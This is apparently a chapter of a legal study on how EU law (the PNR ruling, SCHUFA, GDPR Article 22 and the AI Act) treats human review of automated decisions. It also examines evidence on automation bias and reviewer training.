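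Suppose the officer in Brussels sees only a risk score of 93 out of 100. The officer can check whether the booking data are accurate but can't check the reasoning, because the system doesn't show any. If the system instead showed that the passenger matched a rule such as "paid in cash, booked the day before, took a roundabout route", the officer could at least check whether each fact is true and whether there is an innocent explanation. Objective review criteria would be of little use with only a score, because the officer would have no reasoning to apply them to.

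Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, points out that the exclusion covers only AI systems that change their criteria without any human involvement or are too opaque for a court to check. Some training methods combine machine learning with human intervention, and future software might explain its results well enough. He therefore thinks security agencies could get around the exclusion by choosing such systems.

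Suppose a unit trains a model on old bookings, stops it from learning any further, and has an official approve it before use. The argument from the word "pre-determined" may no longer apply, because a person has fixed the criteria in advance. The argument from opacity still applies unless the reviewer can see which facts led to the hit. The opacity argument is also easier to use against other screening systems, because it follows from what a reviewer has to do and from Article 47 rather than from one word in one directive. The Court did not extend it to those systems in this case, so a lawyer would have to argue by analogy.

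### What the judgment leaves open

Thönnes looked for the review criteria in the judgment and "failed to find them". The Court did say that the Member State lays down rules and must ensure that the unit establishes the criteria, so a police unit sets much of the standard for reviewing its own work. The Court didn't require an outside body to approve the criteria, but it did require the data protection officer and the supervisory authority to monitor the automated processing, and the officer to have access to the risk profiles and databases (paragraph 212). According to the European Commission, this officer already helped develop and revise the risk profiles in many units in 2020. The officer could presumably do the same for the review criteria.

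The legal form that the guidance for reviewers must take is less clear. For the choice of databases and risk criteria, the Court said that "national legislation" must contain clear and precise rules (paragraph 180). For reviewers, it said only that "Member States" must lay down such rules. The difference may be accidental, but it suggests that parliament need not enact all of the guidance. Paragraph 206 also suggests this, since it addresses the passenger unit, which can't pass a statute. The most natural arrangement would be to put the basic rules in a law or decree and the working criteria in an internal document. If everything were in an internal document that the head of the unit could rewrite at any time, it would be hard to argue that the Member State had laid down any rules.

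It is also uncertain how detailed the criteria must be. An instruction to forward "suspicious" hits is surely too vague, because two conscientious officers could disagree about the same file. A points table that dictates the answer would produce uniform decisions, but it would leave the officer no room for judgment, and the directive requires an individual review. The Court's phrase "guidance and support" suggests something in between, with written criteria that set out what to check and how much weight it usually has but leave officers to judge the case.

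The Court also did not say whether the unit must publish its criteria. The authorities need not show them to the passenger during the administrative procedure, but she must be able to understand how they work (paragraph 210), and a court may examine the grounds and evidence later (paragraph 211). The unit may have a good reason to keep some criteria secret, because smugglers who knew which explanations persuade an officer could prepare them. This reason is much weaker for an instruction to compare dates of birth, which a smuggler can't easily exploit.

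### Did the Court rewrite the directive?

Thönnes thinks the Court should have struck the directive down, following its own example in *Digital Rights Ireland*. In his view, the directive survived as "a strange beast altered beyond recognition". Under the directive, units keep the data for five years, but the Court reduced this to six months for most passengers. The directive also allows Member States to include all flights within the EU, but the Court limited this to situations of real terrorist threat, with only selected routes included at other times. Thönnes argues that a court cannot interpret a law in a way that contradicts its text. He discloses that he worked until 2021 on a similar case against the directive for the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil liberties group.

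This objection is strong for the storage period, where the Court replaced the number in the directive with a different one. It is weaker for the reviewer's guidelines in paragraph 205, because the directive requires an individual review but doesn't say how to carry it out. The Court filled that gap without contradicting the text.

The Court has some further support in recital 22, where the legislature wrote that the directive's application should ensure full respect for fundamental rights and include the "necessary safeguards". The recital doesn't mention guidelines for reviewers, so the Court still had to decide that guidelines were among these safeguards. This reading can fairly be called creative, but it is not arbitrary, given how much the Court had come to rely on the review.

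Striking the directive down would have caused problems too. Biltgen recalls that after *Digital Rights Ireland*, Member States tried to base their communications-data laws mainly on a different directive. The Court had to deal with those laws in later cases. Similarly, without the passenger-data directive, the EU duty of individual review would have disappeared, while national screening laws might have stayed in force until someone challenged each of them. This is the best argument for Irion's description of the ruling as a repair.

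The repair has a drawback for opponents of mass screening, because the more the Court trusts human review, the more automated screening it can allow. Units may go on screening every passenger who enters or leaves the EU. Thönnes also doubts that any review criteria could fix the extreme rate of false positives, because the people sought are so rare. He is right about the computer's hits, but review criteria affect the next step. In the example of 6,000 hits, a fairly good review reduces the share of innocent people among those flagged from 83% to 33%. Better guidelines can't settle whether this justifies checking a million passengers to find 1,000, because that depends on the system as a whole.

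Legal scholars have also criticised the Court for not assessing the risks of discrimination thoroughly enough. The Court repeated the directive's rule that risk profiles may "in no circumstances" use characteristics such as ethnic origin, but two paragraphs later it wrote that authorities cannot "generally" rely on them (paragraph 199). The language of the case was French, so "generally" may just be an awkward translation.

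The Court relied on reviewers to exclude discriminatory results, but a reviewer sees one hit at a time. Suppose a rule about a certain route and ticket type flags 300 people in a month, and 240 of them belong to the same minority. An officer who handles three of these hits sees three ordinary bookings and has no reason to suspect the rule. The unit can't easily count the 240 either, because the directive prohibits it from processing data that reveal ethnic origin. A neutral feature can still stand in for ethnic origin, although national authorities told the European Commission that profiles based on ethnic origin were impossible because their systems block or delete such data. Nationality is an obvious candidate, since airlines may transmit it and it isn't on the directive's list of forbidden characteristics.

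Criteria for individual hits can't solve this problem on their own. Someone in the unit would have to look at many hits together and ask why one rule so often flags people with similar names, destinations or family ties. The unit could use the documentation under paragraph 207 for this, if officers record their reasons in a form that others can compare.

### What the Member States did afterwards

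Governments were slow to accept the consequences of the ruling, and much of their early discussion concerned flights within the EU. In 2022 the Czech government, which then chaired the Council, wrote in a note to the other Member States that there were "strong operational reasons" to keep screening these flights. Several national delegations saw significant disadvantages in covering only selected flights, according to Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights*, and the note proposed exploring "viable alternatives" that might comply with the ruling. Members of the European Parliament suspected an attempt to circumvent the ruling and raised this with the Commission in November 2022. The Commission assured them that Member States wanted to comply, according to Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply*.

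Thönnes predicted that most national laws would conflict with the new requirements and that courts would have to resolve the conflicts case by case. He expected litigation in Germany to test the German law. The Belgian law had to be checked against the ruling first, because the Belgian Constitutional Court had asked the questions and the answers bind it. De Capitani (2023), in *Passenger name record (PNR) data*, argued that the judgment should have prompted a review of the national laws and complained that it had not.

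In March 2025 the European Data Protection Board was still issuing recommendations on how to apply the judgment. In *EDPB adopts statement on the implementation of the PNR directive* (2025), Malta's data protection authority (IDPC) summarised the Board's message as an "urgent need" to amend national laws. The Board's July 2026 version of its statement changed only a footnote, so it isn't evidence of progress or further delay. Some units may have written good review criteria in the meantime, since internal criteria don't require a new law and needn't be public.

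A passenger's lawyer doesn't have to wait for the legislature, because authorities and courts must interpret national law consistently with the directive and may not rely on a reading of the directive that conflicts with fundamental rights (paragraph 87). The woman from Casablanca could therefore ask a Belgian court which criteria the officer applied to her hit, even if Belgian law said only that an officer must review it. If the unit had no criteria, the government would have to explain how it had complied with paragraph 206.

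## When does human involvement fail to count as review?

If officers in a passenger unit click "confirmed" on every hit without opening the file, they are not reviewing anything, however good the unit's written criteria are. That would breach the PNR Directive, but neither the directive nor the 2022 ruling specifies when a person's involvement is too slight to count as review. Most of the law on this comes from disputes about loans and taxi apps, and concerns the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR.

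### Two readings of "solely"

Under a literal reading of "based solely on automated processing", any human action in the process takes a decision outside the ban. A bank could then avoid the ban by paying an employee to press a button that sends out each refusal its software has prepared. Under the other reading, a person's involvement counts only if it is meaningful.

Europe's data protection authorities have preferred the second reading since 2017, when they wrote joint guidelines on automated decisions. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, quotes the main passages. Under the guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and its oversight of a decision must be more than "a token gesture". The guidelines don't bind a court, but the literal reading is hard to defend, since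 any organisation could escape the ban by hiring someone to approve decisions without reviewing them.

An organisation has a strong incentive to show that a person was involved, because if it can't, it needs one of the exceptions and must give people meaningful information about the logic of the system.

### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as others in the group have. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method. It withheld the factors and their weights, claiming they were trade secrets, and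 said its clients made the actual decisions.

Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. That court noticed a gap in the law. If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score's logic. The lender would have to explain it but couldn't, because SCHUFA had never told it how the score worked (paragraph 23). The Wiesbaden court therefore asked the Court of Justice whether the score could itself be the decision.

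The Court answered on 7 December 2023, in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), that it could. This was its first ruling on Article 22, according to Noguera, in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*. The Court set out three conditions (paragraph 43):

1. There must be a decision.
2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing.
3. It must have legal effects for the person or affect them similarly significantly.

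The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to cover the calculation of a credit score (paragraphs 44 to 46). It dealt with "solely" in one paragraph, and considered that condition met because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and the Wiesbaden court had described it as automated in its question (paragraph 47). On the third condition, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. It concluded that the score played "a determining role" and was therefore itself a decision (paragraphs 48 to 50).

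According to Noguera's description of the case, a bank employee took the final decision on the loan. The Court did not examine what that employee did, and did not need to, because it applied the word "solely" to the making of the score, where nobody intervened. It used the bank's behaviour only as evidence of how much the score mattered.

The Court's main reason was the risk of circumvention (paragraphs 61 and 62). If a score counted only as a preparatory step, two companies could split a loan decision so that a computer at one in effect refused the loan and a person at the other signed the letter. The applicant would then lose the protection of Article 22. According to Noguera, companies had generally assumed before the ruling that having a person take the final step was enough to keep them outside Article 22.

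Credit scoring can still be lawful after the ruling, but SCHUFA needed an exception because the Court held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it (paragraph 52). The only national law that might have authorised the scoring was a provision of the German data protection act. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this was enough, partly because the provision regulates how companies use scores and not how SCHUFA makes them. The Court left that question to the Wiesbaden court (paragraphs 71 and 72), but said that an authorising law must include measures to reduce errors and at least the rights to obtain human intervention, give one's view and challenge the decision (paragraph 66).

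### What this means for a reviewer who nearly always agrees

After *SCHUFA*, an organisation can't treat a computer's result as advice just because a person signs off on it. Eerste Kamer (2025), a Dutch Senate document, likewise concludes that Article 22 can apply even if a person takes the final decision. If the Belgian passenger unit confirmed nearly every hit, the woman from Casablanca could argue that the decision to stop her was automated.

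She would have to argue by analogy, because the Court was interpreting the GDPR and the unit's work falls under the Law Enforcement Directive. The analogy is close, since Article 11 of that directive also covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". The facts would be a bigger problem for her. Reviewers across the EU dropped about four out of five hits in 2019, so an ordinary hit has far less influence than a low SCHUFA score.

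It is unclear how much influence is enough. The Court asked whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score. That test was met because a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, but the Court set no lower limit. If officials follow a tool in 70% of cases, the judgment could be cited both for and against finding that they draw strongly on it.

The Court also stressed that the case involved three parties: the applicant, the scoring company and the bank. When an authority runs its own software and employs its own reviewers, it can explain both, so part of the argument about a gap in protection no longer applies. The point about a determining role still applies, but a judge might then have to decide whether the reviewer's own contribution was meaningful, a question the Court avoided in *SCHUFA*.

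How often a reviewer agrees with an automated system does not by itself show whether they are reviewing its decisions. A high rate of agreement is strong evidence that they aren't only if there is reason to think the system often makes mistakes. Suppose a system gets 5% of its cases wrong. Out of 1,000 results, a perfect reviewer would accept 950, and a reviewer who accepts everything unread would accept all 1,000, so their rates of agreement would be close. If the system gets 80% of its cases wrong, the perfect reviewer would accept only 200, and the one who accepts everything would be easy to identify.

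The words "draws strongly" don't distinguish between these two reviewers. Arguably, the careful one doesn't draw on the score at all, because they examine the evidence and happen to reach the same conclusion. That reading seems fairer, since otherwise an organisation with an accurate system could never take its decisions outside Article 22, however well its staff checked them. But the Court hasn't adopted it, and in *SCHUFA* it was enough that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

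### What regulators look for

Regulators have looked more closely at the reviewer. Under the 2017 guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens built on these criteria in its consultation text of March 2025, using academic research, a few court decisions and its own staff's experience.

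| Criterion | What the reviewer needs | How a review can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Permission to overrule the computer, and the freedom to use it | Staff expect trouble if they disagree |
| Competence | Knowledge of the subject and a general grasp of how the system works | The reviewer can't tell a sound result from a faulty one |
| All relevant data | Access to facts that the system didn't use | The screen shows a risk score and a yes/no choice |
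| Time | Enough of it for what is at stake | A daily target leaves seconds for each case |
| Real influence | A chance to change the outcome | The work is routine, and results pass through unchanged |

Formal authority to change a decision is not enough for a person's involvement to count as review. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites research on Poland's public employment services, where an algorithm sorted unemployed people into profiles. Advisers could correct the profiles but rarely did. Their handbook warned that the system recorded every change, and one adviser recalled a trainer telling staff not to make corrections because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves".

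Passenger units could easily recreate this problem. The Court requires them to document their reviews. If an officer has to write a paragraph to dismiss a hit but can confirm it with one click, a tired officer will confirm it. The obvious remedy is to require reasons for both decisions.

Access to data matters because a reviewer who sees only the data the computer used can catch a miscalculation but not a missing fact. In the Dutch text's example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late. A manager who knows that the worker was at the dentist can clear this up at once. The authority warns that the decision may still be solely automated if the reviewer cannot take such facts into account. The officer in Brussels is in a similar position when a booking lacks a date of birth.

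One person need not have all the competence a review requires. A doctor, for instance, can't be expected to know the software as well as medicine. The authority suggests that when a decision requires specialist knowledge, the people who judge the case could work in a team with colleagues who understand the algorithm. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which can affect even a reviewer with enough time and authority.

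The consultation text sets no minimum time per case because the right amount depends on the decision. It describes a study of people who moderated posts on a large social network after an algorithm had flagged them. They typically had a few seconds for each post. The study concluded that they seemed to be employed partly "to suggest human agency when there is actually very little".

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also proposes ways to check whether a review is real. An organisation can count how often reviewers overrule the computer, though the authority treats this only as a starting point for further investigation. A better test is to plant errors, for example 20 wrong results in 1,000 files. A careful reviewer should find most of them, while one who accepts everything will find none. Reviewers can also decide some cases before they see the computer's answer, or receive a few files that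 the computer didn't select, so that they can't assume it flagged every file they see. But the authority cautions that staff who feel watched may hesitate to disagree with the system.

The authority published the final version of the guidance in July 2025. In *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens presented it as practical help for organisations, and it had stated in the consultation text that the guidance was not a checklist. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) makes the guidance sound more binding than it is by describing what it "requires" and "mandates", including manageable workloads, real authority to override decisions and monitoring of override rates. Departing from the guidance does not in itself break the law, but a company that has ignored all of it will find it hard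 to persuade the same authority that its reviewers do anything useful.

A review that meets all these criteria can still be poor. An officer might have plenty of time, study every file and often overrule the computer, but forward anyone whose surname matches an alert because of a private rule of thumb. The officer's involvement is clearly meaningful, so the result isn't solely automated. Yet the unit would not meet the Court's requirement in *Ligue des droits humains* for uniform practice and objective criteria. The test under Article 22 is only whether a person really took part in the decision, which is a much lower standard.

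### Uber and Ola

Two April 2023 rulings by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal show the difference between an empty review and no review. In both cases, drivers for ride-hailing companies wanted to know how software had made decisions about them.

The drivers in the Uber case had lost their accounts after the company accused them of fraud. Uber replied that its specialist staff had looked into each case. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Court of Appeal held that Uber hadn't shown the human role to be much more than symbolic, partly because the company hadn't explained its staff's qualifications and knowledge. The appeal court ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the decisions. Uber didn't fully comply, and in October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's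 *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing* (2023).

At Ola, a competitor, software deducted money from drivers' earnings. It also gave drivers fraud scores and earnings profiles that could affect which rides they got. There was no meaningful human review to dispute, so the case was mainly about whether the software's output affected drivers enough to count as a decision. The Court of Appeal found that Ola made automated decisions about its drivers. The court's attention to scores that feed into later decisions resembles the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, decided eight months later.

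The largest penalty so far under Article 22 also concerns Uber. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 for events between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, took to the French regulator. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed their accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low.

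The signs of fraud included unnecessary detours and accepting trips without intending to complete them, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". The fine also covers Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the automated decisions. The authority did not say how much of the sum relates to each breach, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

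Uber disputes the decision. It told Sterling that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that in 2021 only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings. It also objected that the authority had examined policies "discontinued years ago", according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026).

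The number of drivers and the age of the policies may be reasons for a lower fine, but they don't show that a person took part in the decisions. The length of a suspension is relevant to whether it significantly affected the driver. Only the claim about permanent deactivations contradicts the finding that nobody was involved, and that claim doesn't cover the temporary suspensions.

Uber also stresses that drivers can dispute a suspension, but this doesn't help its case much either. The GDPR requires a chance to obtain human intervention when an exception permits a solely automated decision, so offering that chance can't take a decision outside the ban. If an account closes on Friday night and nobody reads the driver's objection until Monday, the driver has also lost the weekend's income. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human being should have looked at these decisions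 first.

Uber has appealed the fine, and on 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board noted that there was no final judicial decision. The fine is therefore weak support for any particular standard of review. Even if the courts uphold it, it concerns decisions with no reviewer, so it would give little guidance on the harder cases, in which a reviewer does very little. If Uber shows on appeal that its staff looked at some of the accounts, the judges may have to decide whether that was a real review, as the Court of Appeal did in 2023.

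Another Dutch case may extend the argument to everyday work. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a collective claim, a foundation argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software decides which driver gets which ride. No company could have a person check every ride before offering it. The case will probably depend much more on whether these decisions significantly affect drivers and whether an exception applies than on the quality of any review.

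An outsider can usually prove from the system's design that there was no review. A log showing that the software closed an account at 3:12 a.m. and that no employee had opened the file leaves little room for dispute. An empty review is harder to prove because the log looks normal, with an officer's name beside each decision. The proof depends on how long the officer spent on each file, what the instructions said and what happened to colleagues who disagreed. The organisation has this information, but the person it decided about doesn't. The GDPR helps by making organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply with its basic principles, as the Court recalled in *SCHUFA* (paragraph 67).

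### Selecting people for a check

The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, which uses automated tools to select people for checks, has had trouble with this kind of proof. In its advice of October 2024, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that authorities may select people this way without a specific law if staff then assess, with meaningful human intervention, whether the selection should have consequences. The authority using the tool must also examine the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically. According to parliamentary answers (Tweede Kamer, 2025), the selection may lead only to steps such as asking questions or gathering information until a person has handled the case.

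In August 2025 the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, urgently asked for a plan to test the selection tools of the tax authority (Belastingdienst) against Article 22 (*Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025). According to the Belastingdienst's reply, one of the regulator's concerns was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax authority could not yet show that it did. These are different failings, because officials may have reviewed some files properly but kept no record. A taxpayer who wants to challenge the result can't tell which happened.

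The Dutch advice is compatible with *SCHUFA* as long as officials often clear the people the computer selects. It becomes harder to defend if nearly every selection leads to a correction or a penalty. Even the first questions can be a burden, for example if a small business has to produce three years of invoices. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recognises that a request for further information could significantly affect someone, but its guidance leaves open when an effect is significant enough for Article 22. Air passengers have clearer protection, because the PNR Directive requires human review before the unit passes a hit to the police.

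### Will Article 22 change?

The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would change Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions. According to PPC Land, the proposal would also explicitly let an organisation rely on automation alone even if a human could make the decision.

The proposal would mostly affect the exception for contracts. A company that relies on this exception today has to argue that the automated decision is necessary, and a critic can object that an employee could have made it instead. The proposal would rule out that objection. According to PPC Land, the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the new text. This is plausible, though Uber would still have had to meet the other conditions and inform its drivers.

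The proposal keeps the word "solely", so *SCHUFA* and the criteria for meaningful involvement would still determine which decisions need an exception. But companies might have less reason to stage a review, because they could more easily defend an openly automated decision.

None of this is law yet. The Court returned to Article 22 in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but that case concerned what a company must tell people about an automated decision and did not settle how much a reviewer has to do. National courts and regulators still apply the existing text. PPC Land reports that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before it would visit their homes.

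## Must reviewers be trained, and does training work?

The Court has never held that Member States must train their reviewers. Its 2022 air-passenger ruling requires both adequate human resources for review (paragraph 180) and rules to ensure a uniform practice (paragraph 205). A passenger information unit could appear to meet both requirements with enough staff and a good manual, even if its officers were untrained. Whether that is enough depends partly on how broadly these two paragraphs can be read and partly on legislation.

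### What can be drawn from the rulings

The argument from paragraph 180 is that "adequate" must refer to what the staff can do as well as how many there are, because an officer who can't tell an expired alert from a valid one doesn't improve the quality of the review.

The need for uniform practice is probably a stronger argument for training. Suppose that, under the unit's criteria, officers may confirm a match only if two details besides the name agree. One officer counts nationality as a detail, while a colleague considers it too common to count. They would reach different results for the woman on the flight from Casablanca, even though both had read the same criteria. To prevent this, someone has to explain the criteria and work through examples with the staff.

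A government could argue that it can get consistent decisions in other ways, such as recruiting experienced investigators, having a supervisor recheck a sample of files, or building software that shows every officer the same questions in the same order. This seems right, because the Court specified the result and left the means to the Member States. A duty to train therefore has to be inferred, and the inference is strongest when a unit can't show any other way of keeping its officers consistent.

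The Slovak eKasa ruling came closer to imposing a training duty by requiring officials to know their system's weaknesses, but it doesn't bind other Member States.

Some EU legislation mentions training. Under the rules on the Schengen Information System (SIS), staff must receive training on data security, fundamental rights and the system's procedures before they get access, and periodically afterwards. An officer who opens an SIS alert to check a hit should therefore already have had some training. The ETIAS Regulation has a similar rule for the national units. Under the Law Enforcement Directive, an authority's data protection officer must monitor how it trains staff who handle personal data. However, none of these rules requires training on how often hits are wrong or when to reject one.

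### Literacy, awareness and authority in the AI Act

The AI Act deals more directly with how the reviewer relates to the machine. It divides duties between providers, who develop an AI system, and deployers, who use it. Most of the relevant ones apply only to high-risk systems, which include many used in policing, migration, employment and access to public services.

Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reprint it in full. The provider must deliver the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

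- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- stop the system safely

The AI Act's provision on automation bias appears to be the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and it names no other, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). It requires only that the provider enable overseers to *remain aware* that they may rely on the machine too much. An on-screen warning might satisfy this requirement, but an officer who reads it every day may still confirm every output.

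Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the duty falls on the wrong party. The bias arises in the deployer's office, and its causes include motivation and the way work is organised, which the provider can't control. Even an excellent warning from the provider may not help reviewers in a passenger unit whose managers allow them 30 seconds per hit.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority", along with the support they need. This is the clearest training requirement in EU law for people who oversee automated systems. It doesn't specify a syllabus, a number of hours or a test, and it doesn't oblige the deployer to run a course, because the deployer could appoint people who learned the job elsewhere. But a deployer that assigns an untrained person to oversee a high-risk system would break the rule even if that person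 made no mistakes.

Article 4 covers every AI system, including those that aren't high-risk. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. The new text adds that nobody has to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The legislature explained that the stricter duty didn't suit all organisations and burdened small companies in particular.

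That reason has little to do with police forces, but the softer wording applies to them too. A unit that offers its officers a reasonable course has probably complied with Article 4, even if some of them learned nothing. The amendment did not change Article 26(2), which still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to actually have the necessary training. The new Article 4 alone would therefore not justify using an untrained reviewer for such a system.

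### The two-person check

Article 14(5) contains the AI Act's strictest rule on verification. It covers remote biometric identification, for example when a system compares the faces of passers-by on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover a system that only checks whether a traveller is the person shown in their passport.

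The two-person requirement comes much closer to individual review than the rest of Article 14 because it applies to each result. A large exception covers systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. In these fields, a wrong identification can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

But the exception applies only where a law treats the second check as disproportionate, so a police force can't invoke it just because it is short of staff. Without such a law, two people must still do the check. The exception also removes only the separate verification by a second person, so the force would still have to assign oversight to trained people under Article 26(2).

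The rule wouldn't have helped the woman on the Brussels flight, because the computer matched her name, not her face. A government might also object that two checks cost twice as much. In the earlier example of a country with 295,000 hits a year, a second ten-minute check would require about 30 more officers.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the EU separated the AI amendments from the rest of the Digital Omnibus and passed them quickly so they would take effect before then. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, and Articles 14 and 26 now start to apply between 2027 and 2030, depending on the system.

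| Duty | Systems | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, supporting AI literacy | All AI systems | Since 2 February 2025, in the softer form since 27 July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk uses on the Act's own list, such as policing and migration | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk systems for public authorities that are already in use when the duties start | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
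| The whole Act, apart from its prohibitions | AI components of the EU's large migration and security databases, if in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

The last row comes from Article 111(1), which the 2026 amendment left unchanged. The databases include SIS, VIS and ETIAS. A component that enters service after 2 August 2027 doesn't get the extra time, so if ETIAS starts late, its obligations under the AI Act could apply sooner.

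A national passenger unit's software is not on that list of EU databases. If the software counts as high-risk AI and is already running in December 2027, the unit has until 2 August 2030 to comply. The delay doesn't affect the duties in the PNR Directive or the Court's 2022 ruling, which already apply. But for several years, a lawyer who wants to show that an officer needed training will have to argue mostly from those older sources. The Commission must also write guidelines on the high-risk rules, which must now cover Article 26. It may eventually use them to explain what "necessary training" means.

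### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

All these duties assume that a competent reviewer will notice when a result is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption in several ways, with mixed results.

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants read an invented personnel case in which a prediction about an employee conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In all three experiments, which involved 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants, the first group was no more likely to follow the prediction than the second.

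The researchers therefore found no automation bias, in the sense of special deference to a machine. But the experiment would show no difference even if people often followed bad advice, as long as they did so equally often whether it came from a computer or a colleague. The result therefore does not show that people reject bad advice from a computer.

The second study did find what the researchers call selective adherence, meaning that participants were more likely to accept a negative prediction when it fitted a stereotype about an ethnic minority. This is a serious problem because reviewers may find the discriminatory hits that the Court expects them to catch especially plausible. The civil servants in the third study did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused many parents of childcare benefit fraud, and Alon-Barkat and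 Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group of officials who hadn't heard about the scandal.

In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some worked with a system that discriminated by gender and others with one designed to be fair. Participants followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the advice. This is some support for written guidelines as well as training, though the findings may not apply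 to police officers, whose incentives differ from those of bank employees.

A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined more than a hundred experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, use the review to argue that a "human in the loop" offers little assurance. The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Working together also tended to produce losses when the AI was better than the person and gains when it wasn't.

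Wilson and colleagues infer from this last result that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. That doesn't quite follow. If a machine gets 95% of cases right and reviewed decisions are right 92% of the time, the reviewer has made things worse than the machine alone. But the outcome may still be better than with an older machine that was right 80% of the time and a reviewer who raised that to 85%. The review also found that people with AI generally did better than people without it.

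The result is fairly encouraging for passenger screening. When most hits are wrong, an officer with a passport number and a copy of the alert should be better at judging a hit than the computer that produced it. The case for review by an individual officer gets weaker as the system becomes more accurate, at least if the only aim is to reduce errors. Since the Hadopi ruling, review has had another aim, because the Court also wanted a person to weigh the rights at stake.

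### What training adds

Few of these experiments tested training itself. The most direct test comes from aviation. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) had people perform a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants who were trained about automation bias were less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the aid, but no less likely to miss a problem it failed to report.

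The first kind of error is the one that matters for individual review, because the officer sees only passengers the computer has flagged. The result therefore supports training reviewers, but gives much less support to the broader idea that trained staff can supervise a whole system, which would include noticing the people it wrongly fails to flag.

In the same experiment, crews of two missed as many problems and followed as many wrong instructions as people working alone. This is a reason for caution about the two-person check in Article 14(5), although the crews worked together and the rule requires two people to verify the identification separately. If the second officer can see that the first has already clicked "confirmed", the checks may not be separate in practice, and adding a second person may not help.

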